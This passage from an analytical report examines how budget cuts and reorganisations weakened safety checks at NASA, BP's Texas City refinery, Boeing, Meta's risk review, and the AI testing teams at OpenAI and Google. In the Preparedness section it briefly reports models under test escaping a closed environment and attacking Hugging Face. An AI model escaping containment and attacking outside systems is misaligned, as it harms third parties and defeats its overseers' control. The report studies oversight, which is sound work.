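In a synopsis that Spaceflight Now reproduced, the investigators said the accident was "likely related in some degree to NASA's budgets", as well as to the agency's history and culture. They thought the programme was "operating too close to too many margins" and had little money left for unexpected technical problems. But they found "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safety. A 1994 analysis had called the early cuts a "healthy tightening up".

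### BP's Texas City refinery

Money and failed checks were much more closely linked at Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers at the BP oil refinery there restarted a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the liquid was 158 feet deep at 1:04 p.m., but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. Liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack, and at 1:20 p.m. the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

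After BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP's chief executive set a target in 1999 of cutting business units' cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level. Texas City's fixed costs fell by 23% in a year. Its capital spending on safe operation and on complying with health, safety and environmental law fell by 45%. These cuts followed years of savings under Amoco, and total maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999.

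In late 2004, BP's refinery executives issued a "challenge" to cut budgets by another 25% in 2005, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. The explosion at the Texas City refinery happened less than three months into 2005, so the new target can't explain why the equipment was already in poor condition.

In 2002, before the explosion, BP's own analysts wrote that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". A 2003 review found that managers had left most recommended fixes undone because of budget constraints. Investigators later found no record of any work in the five years before the accident on the tower's level transmitter, which gave operators false readings. Its data sheet was out of date, and technicians had probably calibrated it for the wrong liquid density.

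This is strong evidence that cost-cutting weakened maintenance, and that poor maintenance helped cause the explosion. The investigators still had to infer that a bigger budget would have led someone to fix this transmitter. Managers knew before the restart that the transmitter and two other pieces of equipment were malfunctioning, and went ahead anyway.

Between 1998 and 2004, BP also halved the budget of the department that trained staff at Texas City and neighbouring plants, and cut the department from 28 people to eight. BP replaced much of the classroom teaching with computer courses, and the head of training told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that this was "definitely a cost decision". Operators received no training in the danger of overfilling a tower. The department had pressed for simulators since 2000, but managers objected to the cost.

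The control room was also understaffed. BP had merged two control-room jobs into one in 1999 and later added a third unit to that job. A safety review called for a second operator at every start-up, but managers did not provide one for this part of the unit. The operator on duty had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Better training, a simulator or a rested colleague might have prevented the accident, but the records aren't enough to establish that any one of them would have.

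In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. This decision is perhaps the most direct link between money and the explosion, though it did not involve testing.

Maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004 because the refinery had to pay for unplanned shutdowns and broken equipment. A larger maintenance budget can therefore be a sign that prevention has failed. In July 2004, managers also reported the refinery's "best ever" rate of personal injuries. This was reassuring but misleading, because the rate counts accidents such as falls and is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

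BP disputed the investigators' conclusion about cost-cutting. A spokesperson said the company's own investigation had not identified funding decisions as root causes, according to *CSB*, an article in the workplace safety magazine EHS Today. But the internal documents from 2002 and 2003 make it hard to argue that budgets did not matter, since BP's own staff had blamed spending cuts for the refinery's condition long before the disaster.

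### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor and that pilots were not informed about the software.

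Boeing was under pressure to develop a competitor to the Airbus A320neo quickly and cheaply. According to the aviation news site AirInsight, the committee cited a reduction in the hours for testing cockpit systems as an example of how Boeing cut costs. This is good evidence that Boeing planned to do less of this testing, but it doesn't show that the hours it cut would have exposed the danger in MCAS.

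Boeing's simulator sessions during development showed that pilots might not quickly diagnose the malfunction that later caused both MAX crashes, yet the company changed neither the design nor the training, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. More simulator time would not have helped with this problem unless someone had acted on the results. The shorter testing may have hidden other faults, but that is a guess.

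The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions, secrecy by Boeing's managers and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is less independent than the other two investigations, though it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If so, an unsafe aircraft passed the checks that the rules required.

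### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Investigators study disasters, so they rarely look at companies that cut costs and had no accident. Suppose 80% of refineries cut their maintenance budgets and the cuts had no effect on safety. Investigators would still find earlier budget cuts at about 80% of the refineries that exploded.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that an independent panel had found significant safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries. Only the Texas City refinery had a disaster on this scale. Even there, most earlier start-ups of the same unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower, and the vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents since 1994. In these rough comparisons, such weaknesses rarely led to catastrophe, so chance and other decisions must also have mattered. For example, all the deaths occurred in or near office trailers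 that BP had placed too close to the unit.

One BP refinery manager considered the 25% cut of 1999 unsafe and refused to make it in full. Comparing that refinery's later record with Texas City's would be more informative than studying the Texas City explosion alone. But a manager who resists cuts may also be more careful in other ways, so the cuts might not fully explain any difference between the two refineries.

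Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that removing duplicate checks was the biggest threat to Shuttle crews since the Challenger disaster of 1986. Garcia was warning about mistakes in preparing the Shuttle for launch, and investigators did not blame such mistakes for the later loss of Columbia. NASA's leaders also had reassuring advice at the time, including an internal review that concluded they could safely remove another 5,900 people.

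Before most of the cuts took place, other experts already expected an accident. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that between 97% and 99% of Shuttle flights would succeed. With a 1% risk on each flight, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 34 flights is 29%. Doubling the risk to 2% raises that chance to 50%, which is only about 1.7 times as high, so the loss of one Shuttle is weak evidence that the cuts made flying more dangerous.

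The investigators were also looking for organisational causes from the start. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board decided early on that the accident probably had roots in NASA's history and culture, and widened its inquiry to cover budgets and politics. The Texas City investigators deliberately followed its approach. The two inquiries' shared emphasis on organisational causes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that view independently.

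Hindsight is less likely to distort accounts of BP's 25% cost-cutting target than accounts of the gradual drift Rasmussen described, because executives set the target openly and in writing. It can still affect which documents investigators choose to quote.

### Records that reveal a cut in testing

Investigators could not have established most of these findings from public accounts alone. The Columbia and Texas City teams each reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and together they held nearly 600 interviews. The table lists the most useful kinds of internal records and what someone would need to request from an AI developer.

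| Record | What investigators learned from it | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget requests and replies | NASA asked the White House for $600 million to repair ageing facilities and got none of it | Testing teams' requests for staff and computing power, with the answers |
| Staff numbers by task | BP's training department shrank from 28 people to eight | Number of testers on each team, including people who moved elsewhere |
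| Checks planned and carried out | Kennedy cut mandatory government inspections by more than 80% | Test hours planned and run, and the dates when testers received each model |
| Waivers and approvals | Some Shuttle parts flew without the formal review that NASA required | Signed exceptions to testing rules, and launches that lacked an approval |
| Unfinished safety work | BP completed 79% of its process safety actions in 2004, down from 95% in 2002 | Known flaws at launch, and who agreed to accept them |
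| Staff warnings | A BP supervisor told managers five months before the explosion that the control room needed two operators | Testers' objections and managers' replies |

BP reviewed the safety effects of equipment changes, but generally not those of budget cuts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) therefore called on the workplace safety regulator to make companies evaluate the safety effects of downsizing, reorganisations and budget cuts. Such a rule would create a record of the expected risks before anyone knew the outcome.

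Internal records can also be wrong. At Kennedy, inspectors formally rejected work in only 20 of 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003. Interviews revealed that managers discouraged rejections and told inspectors to help contractors fix faults without recording them. At Texas City, BP had recorded on a safety form that it had set up regular emergency drills for the tower's operators, but audits in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence of such a programme. According to one employee's records, every operator had received a performance appraisal, but an audit found that only 25% had.

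## Meta's replacement of risk reviewers with automated review

In 2025 Meta began replacing human review of most product changes with an automated process, and that October it cut more than 100 jobs from its risk division. Leaked documents, staff memos and the company's replies describe both steps, which makes this the best-documented case of a technology company changing who checks its releases and how. There is strong evidence that the checks changed, and good evidence that Meta has fewer people to carry them out. The evidence that the savings went to AI is much weaker, and there is no public evidence that harm followed.

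### From human approval to a questionnaire

For years, reviewers at Meta checked whether each new feature of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. People did almost all of this work, as Allyn and Bond reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), an investigation for the US broadcaster NPR. Product teams couldn't release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. The table compares this process with the one described in internal documents that NPR obtained.

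| Step | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the change | Human reviewers evaluate what the product team plans to release | The product team fills in a questionnaire |
| Deciding | Risk assessors approve the change or hold it back | In most cases the team gets an "instant decision", which lists risks and requirements |
| Confirming | The change waits for the assessors' approval | The product team verifies that it has met the requirements |
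| Human review | Every change, by default | Some cases, such as those with new risks or where the team wants more feedback |

The product team for the AI reply button might answer that the feature reads private messages. The system could then require a notice to users and a limit on how long Meta's servers keep the text. The engineers would build both, confirm that they had, and launch the feature. But if they forgot that a separate error-diagnosis tool also stores copies of the messages, the questionnaire would not reveal it. A human reviewer might have asked about such tools, or might have missed the problem too.

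Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams". He wrote that automating reviews and giving those teams more say in 90% of cases would simplify decisions. An employee told Allyn and Bond that the roll-out sped up in April and May. Meta's privacy review alone had covered about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. At that rate, 90% would be about 1,260 automated reviews a month, leaving about 140 for human reviewers.

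A second figure of 90% has caused some confusion. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) concerns moderators, who check what users post. Moderators work on products already in use, so the plan provides little evidence about pre-release testing.

It is also unclear how much of the new review involves AI in the usual sense. Allyn and Bond describe an AI-powered system that makes most of the decisions. But Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, has said that the tool flags requirements and does not decide how risky a project is, according to the data-protection news site CPO Magazine. If Sherman is right, Meta is less exposed to an AI model's mistakes but depends more on product teams to describe their own work accurately. A fixed set of questions may also miss risks that its writers did not anticipate.

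Meta presents the change as both an expansion of its risk review and a saving. In *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), a discussion between Fennessy and Sherman for a privacy professionals' association, the organisers said the company had added new kinds of risk to its review process while automating more of it. A product change might therefore go through more checks, with less human attention to each.

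### What the law requires Meta to review

Meta cannot abolish privacy review because a US regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), requires it. In 2012, the FTC accused the company, then called Facebook, of misleading users about their privacy. Facebook settled by accepting an order to maintain a privacy programme. The FTC later accused it of breaking that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules. In *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy*, Protti (2020) described his job as helping the company make the changes the settlement required.

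The stricter rules took effect in April 2020. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, Meta must conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and must document how it decided to deal with the risks. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) also requires the company to record any safeguards it knew of but chose not to use, and why. These records would help anyone investigating a later failure, because they show what the company knew before the launch.

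The FTC's description of this requirement does not specify whether a person has to carry out the review. Meta can therefore argue that an automated decision complies, provided the privacy programme as a whole still works. An independent assessor checks whether it does. Meta chooses the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and the assessments are every two years for 20 years, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The assessor has to examine the programme independently and may not base its conclusions on managers' assertions.

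The FTC's privacy order protects privacy review at Meta, but it does not appear to require integrity reviews, which look for risks such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods, or tests of whether an AI model is safe. The order does require Meta to protect the "integrity" of personal information, but the FTC defines that as preventing unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification of the data. Meta would probably face less legal risk if it weakened integrity reviews or AI safety tests than if it weakened privacy review.

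In May 2023 the FTC proposed going further by barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied fully and had no material gaps. The assessor would have had the power to delay launches, which external testers of AI models generally lack. Meta contested the proposal on many grounds, including that the FTC had no authority to reopen the settlement. While Meta's appeals were still before the courts, the FTC ruled that it did have this authority.

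Users in the European Union were partly exempt from the 2025 change. Allyn and Bond reported that, according to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU. *Internal documents*, from the German technology news site heise online, attributes the exception to stricter European law. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires large platforms to do more to protect users from harmful content. This fits the prediction that companies will be slower to cut checks required by law. But keeping decisions in Ireland doesn't necessarily mean that a person there reviews every change.

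### The job cuts

Protti told the risk division in October 2025 that it would lose staff. In a memo quoted by Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, he wrote that moving from individual manual reviews to a consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". He said Meta therefore needed fewer people in some areas, but he did not say how many jobs would go. More than 100 employees were let go, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*. Insiders said that most of those leaving reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

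The cuts affected product risk programme managers, a shared services team and the Global Security & Privacy team. Meta merged the security and privacy team with the data protection officer's team and staff who prepare for new regulation, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. A specialist blogger infers in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* that these were the teams responsible for complying with the FTC settlement.

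This is good evidence that Meta lost human reviewing capacity, but outsiders can't tell whether the loss was large without knowing how many reviewers it had. The loss also doesn't necessarily mean that each difficult project now gets less attention. For example, if the 1,260 simple reviews each month had taken two hours each and the 140 difficult ones 20 hours each, automating the simple ones would free 2,520 of 5,320 hours, or 47%. The difficult projects could then still get more human time than before if Meta cut its reviewers by a quarter, but they would get less if it cut them by two-thirds.

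Meta's reasons for the cuts are also uncertain. Its spokesperson, Thomas Richards, said the cuts reflected "the maturity of our program" and would help the company innovate faster. The Week cites reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Radical Compliance finds it plausible that Meta had improved its compliance work enough to need fewer people, after years of hiring too many and then cutting back. It also notes that the published parts of Protti's memo mention automation but not AI.

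These explanations could all be true even if Meta didn't cut reviewers to pay for AI. In the same week, it also laid off 600 people from Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. The company's later statements about offsetting its investments support the claim that it moved money toward AI in general, but they don't show that it spent the money saved on these reviewers' salaries on AI.

It is harder to establish whether the much larger layoffs of 2026 reached the same teams. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) describes a month of anxiety among staff before the cuts in May. The cuts reportedly reached some security and integrity staff, but there seems to be no public account of how many product risk reviewers, if any, left.

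Meta also considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI. It cancelled a second round of layoffs in 2026 because its AI agents had not performed as well as it hoped, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). The cancellation is a reason to doubt forecasts of how much work AI will take over at Meta, including in risk review.

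### Who decides what counts as low risk

Meta says it automates only "low-risk decisions" and keeps human experts for "novel and complex issues". But Allyn and Bond saw documents showing that it was considering automated review for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both may be true, because decisions in these areas vary in risk. A company could reasonably automate its review of a new button colour in teenagers' accounts, which carries almost no risk, but keep human review for a feature that lets strangers message teenagers, which could be dangerous.

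Allyn and Bond report that Meta's product teams now decide whether to ask for a human review. According to The Week, people still review changes with high or novel risks. Both accounts could be true if the system sends obvious dangers to a reviewer and leaves the team to judge the rest. Even then, a team that doesn't recognise a danger may not ask for a review.

Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, which gives them little incentive to look for problems. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of pay predicts this problem when one team does both measured and unmeasured work. Krieger did not object to all automation, but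 thought quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far.

Current and former employees who spoke to Allyn and Bond anonymously were more critical. One former executive expected that launching faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, would create higher risks. Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", saying that outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. A current employee close to the process said that reviewers provide "the human perspective of how things can go wrong". These people knew the work, but some may have had jobs to defend, and they were predicting the effects of a system that was just coming into use.

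Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade and now runs a technology policy firm, gave the change qualified support. She said automated systems could reduce duplicated effort, and that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because people can do only so much in a given time. But she thought people should still check the systems' work. Harbath and Krieger both accept some automation, so their disagreement with Meta would mainly be about how much to automate and how well people check the results.

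The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on who will use a product and in what circumstances. It also argues that AI review can't make up for flawed company policies, and says that Meta changed its rules for chatbots only after news reports that the chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors. The second argument also applies to human reviewers, who may approve the same product if they follow a bad policy. But they can object to the policy, which is harder for a tool that only matches projects to existing requirements.

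### The WhatsApp security lawsuit

Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, alleges that Meta's checks were short of people well before it automated them. He sued the company in September 2025, claiming that it had dismissed him for raising security problems. His complaint, which Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025) reproduces, makes three claims about staffing:

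- In August 2022 Baig told WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, that only ten engineers worked on its security, while companies of similar size needed about 200.
- In September 2024 his team reported that outsiders were copying more than 400 million users' profile photos a day. Managers refused to provide the staff to deal with it.
- At the end of 2024 WhatsApp's head of engineering received a budget for 250 more engineers, and none of it went to Baig's team.

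In the last claim, Baig says the company had money to hire but chose not to spend it on security. The comparison of ten engineers with 200 is less convincing, because it counts only WhatsApp's own security engineers and leaves out any work Meta's central security team did for WhatsApp. Baig's complaint mentions that team, which helped run the red-teaming exercise in which he says he found that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data.

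Most of the complaint concerns the security of a service already in use, but one allegation is about pre-release testing. Baig says that in October 2024 an engineering manager pressed a member of his team to play down the risks of a new login method that let people link WhatsApp to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. He also says that a supervisor told him not to state in writing that WhatsApp was breaking the FTC order, partly because the statement might come out in a lawsuit. If these allegations are true, Meta's internal records may make its products look safer than its own experts believed.

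Meta denies retaliating against Baig. Its spokesperson Carl Woog said the company had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that he was making "distorted claims", according to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025). Meta also disputes Baig's statement that he was WhatsApp's head of security. It told SecurityWeek that he was a software engineering manager with several directors above him, and that senior engineers had independently judged his work inadequate (*Ex-WhatsApp Employee Sues Meta Over Vulnerabilities, Retaliation*). The US workplace safety agency, which handles some whistleblower complaints, dismissed his in 2025. It found no reasonable link between his warnings and the action against him, largely because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour.

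In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, dismissed Baig's suit but allowed him to revise his complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She ruled that he had not given enough facts to show that he had reported violations of securities rules or the elements of fraud, as the law he relied on requires. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has since asked the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version of his complaint.

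The March ruling addressed whether the law protected Baig's warnings, so it did not settle whether WhatsApp had too few security engineers. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) cites a Washington Post report that FTC and SEC staff have interviewed him. For now, the staffing figures are one side's allegations. Even if they are accurate, the 2022 shortage came before both the automation of risk review and the largest increases in AI spending, so neither can have caused it.

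### The missing results

Protti's claim of "more accurate and reliable" outcomes, made without published figures, is the main public statement about how well the new process works. Meta says it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed, but there seem to be no public results from those audits and no public error rates for the automated system or the people it replaced.

The old process also had flaws. An independent assessment of Meta's privacy programme between October 2020 and April 2021 found gaps and weaknesses that, according to the FTC, together presented substantial risks to the public. The FTC removed the number of gaps from the published version, and Meta replied that the agency's preliminary findings were inaccurate or incomplete. People still did almost all the reviews then, so a fair test of automation would compare it with the record of human reviewers,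 including the problems they missed.

A suitable assessment may not exist yet. If later assessments have come exactly two years apart, the period that began in April 2025 covers almost all of the automated roll-out and won't end until April 2027. The assessor for that period will be able to examine Meta's privacy programme independently, but the order doesn't guarantee that the public will see the full results.

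Meta's own audits could provide answers sooner if they are large enough. If one automated decision in 1,000 misses a serious problem, auditors would have to recheck about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. At 1,260 automated reviews a month, they would have to recheck every decision for more than two months. They would also need to examine the product itself, because an auditor who reads only the questionnaire would not learn about the forgotten tool that stores copies of users' messages.

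These audits come after the decision, and The Week describes them as later checks on updates that AI has reviewed. They can help Meta correct a mistake and improve the system, but if the update is already out, the problem may have affected some users. This matters most when Meta can't undo the harm, such as when a feature reveals people's locations to strangers.

Meta could give the same past projects to the automated system and to experienced reviewers who don't know the outcomes, then compare which known problems each finds. If people in Ireland still examine changes under the European exception that the automated system approves elsewhere, Meta could also count how often they object to those changes.

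## How OpenAI and Google reorganised their AI testing teams

Meta dismissed risk reviewers and automated much of their work. OpenAI and Google have mostly kept the people who test their AI models for danger, but have moved them to other teams or managers. Cutting jobs, splitting up a team, changing whom it reports to and withholding computing power are four different things, though news reports often treat them all as cuts to safety. None of the changes in the table is known to have involved layoffs, and there is good evidence in only one case that a team had too little computing power.

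| Change | Staff | Team | Reports to | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | About 25 reassigned | Dissolved | Wider research groups | Reportedly far below what OpenAI promised |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Reassigned | Dissolved | Various managers | Not reported |
| OpenAI safety teams, July 2026 | No cuts reported | Kept | Head of research and safety | Not reported |
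| OpenAI Preparedness, July 2026 | No cuts reported | Disputed | Separate leaders by subject | Not reported |
| Google responsible AI, 2024 | No cuts reported | Moved | Google DeepMind | Not reported |
| Google AI responsibility, September 2026 | No cuts reported | About 90 people moved | Global affairs | Not reported |

### The Superalignment team's missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control future AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to that amount. The team received an ordinary allocation, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra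 processors between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. That amount is fixed, so its share of the total shrinks as the company buys more. If the total grows by a factor of g each year, the share falls from 20% to 20%/gᵗ after t years.

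OpenAI also never told the team how it would count the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the rest at the end. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by mid-2023, used 100 in the first year, and doubled its use every year after that. The table shows the team's share of each year's total under the three readings.

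| Year | Units OpenAI uses | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team would have had 5.3% of the four-year total under the first reading and 1.3% under the other two. Under the last reading, a share of 1% in the first year would have been on schedule. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so it could never have received the large final instalment.

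A team whose share shrinks can still do as much work with 20 units in the fourth year as in the first. But newer models may take more computing power to study. If each year's model needs twice as much as the last for the same set of experiments, the number of experiments a team can run on a fixed allowance halves each year.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to win it computing power. This fits Cyert and March's view that departments bargain over scarce resources. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If so, the quarrel over Altman explains less of the shortage, and OpenAI may never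 have budgeted for its promise.

Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His account and those of Kahn's sources are good evidence that OpenAI withheld resources from the team, particularly as the company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

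They are much weaker evidence about pre-release testing, because Superalignment mainly did research on future systems. Other teams were responsible for testing OpenAI's current models. TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) reports that when OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division in 2023, it made the Safety Systems team responsible for deploying models safely and the Preparedness team responsible for assessing their risks. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. OpenAI could therefore have given Superalignment too few resources and still tested its products more.

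OpenAI was also losing safety staff through resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. By August, he said, about 16 were left. He saw no coordinated plan, "just people sort of individually giving up". This is one former employee's estimate, and it may leave out new recruits. If it is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group to departures within months, more than it is known to have lost through any of its reorganisations.

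### Safety under research managers

OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. It disbanded AGI Readiness in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research elsewhere. He apparently left on good terms, since Obsolete's *End of an Era* notes that OpenAI offered to support his work. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment and gave its members other roles, which the company confirmed to Ropek (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later. It isn't clear that either team tested models before release, so closing them may have had little direct effect on testing.

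The change in July 2026 affected testers more directly. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice president who already ran alignment research and would now head both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Chen said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Zeff, a Wired reporter who saw the memo.

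The reorganisation probably changed less than the headlines suggested. Safety already reported to Chen by the spring, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post relaying a report in The Information. Glaese also reports to Chen, according to the newsletter AI Datum Point. If both are right, safety reported to research before and after July, and the reorganisation added a manager between the head of safety and the top of the company.

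Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". If a company releases eight models a year instead of four and its testing staff stays the same size, each model gets half as many hours of testers' time. Better tools or earlier access to the models could make up for that, and Chen's case for integration depends partly on earlier access.

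Gizmodo, which listed the departures of OpenAI's safety leaders since 2024, pointed out that there was no direct evidence that the company was cutting back its safety procedures to release products faster. The frequent changes might instead reflect a young industry still working out where safety checks belong. That caution is fair, but Ren and colleagues noted that constant reorganisation disrupts institutional memory. A tester who has had three managers in two years may also have trouble persuading any of them to delay a launch.

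### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the risk. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology news site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW had repeated the story without first asking the company for comment. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

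The two sides agree on much of what happened. Different people now lead the work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself. The spokesperson said they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, and the Financial Times described them as senior staff within existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is mostly about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Knowing whether the same number of people spend the same amount of time on these tests would be more useful than an organisation chart, which might not settle the question.

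The Preparedness team had already had several leaders. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as its head in early 2025 and became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete at the time that it had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He held the post for about five months and now works on self-improving AI.

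OpenAI's reasons for the latest change are also disputed. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW connects the change with the company's plan to sell shares to the public and with Altman's instruction to staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. A company about to list its shares has a reason to appear to keep costs low, but merging teams saves little money if everybody keeps their job.

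The timing of the change to Preparedness attracted suspicion because OpenAI had just disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack came before the change, so the change can't have caused it. CTech mentions reports of similar behaviour by models from Anthropic and Meta, which makes it less likely that the way OpenAI organised its testers was the main problem.

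Soon afterwards, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy required it to pause development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks. This is the best public evidence that somebody at OpenAI could still stop work on a model after the reorganisation. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the tests behind it may have begun while Preparedness was still a single team.

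### Google's testers move twice

Google has moved AI safety staff in two directions within about two years. In 2024, chief executive Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams in Google's general research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had already moved to Google's central Trust and Safety group. Pichai said Google was investing more in testing there and spending more on red-teaming, but he gave no figures.

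In early September 2026, Google moved about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The group tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the transfer after seeing an internal email. DeepMind was already restructuring when the group moved. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the restructuring followed delays to DeepMind's models and several prominent departures.

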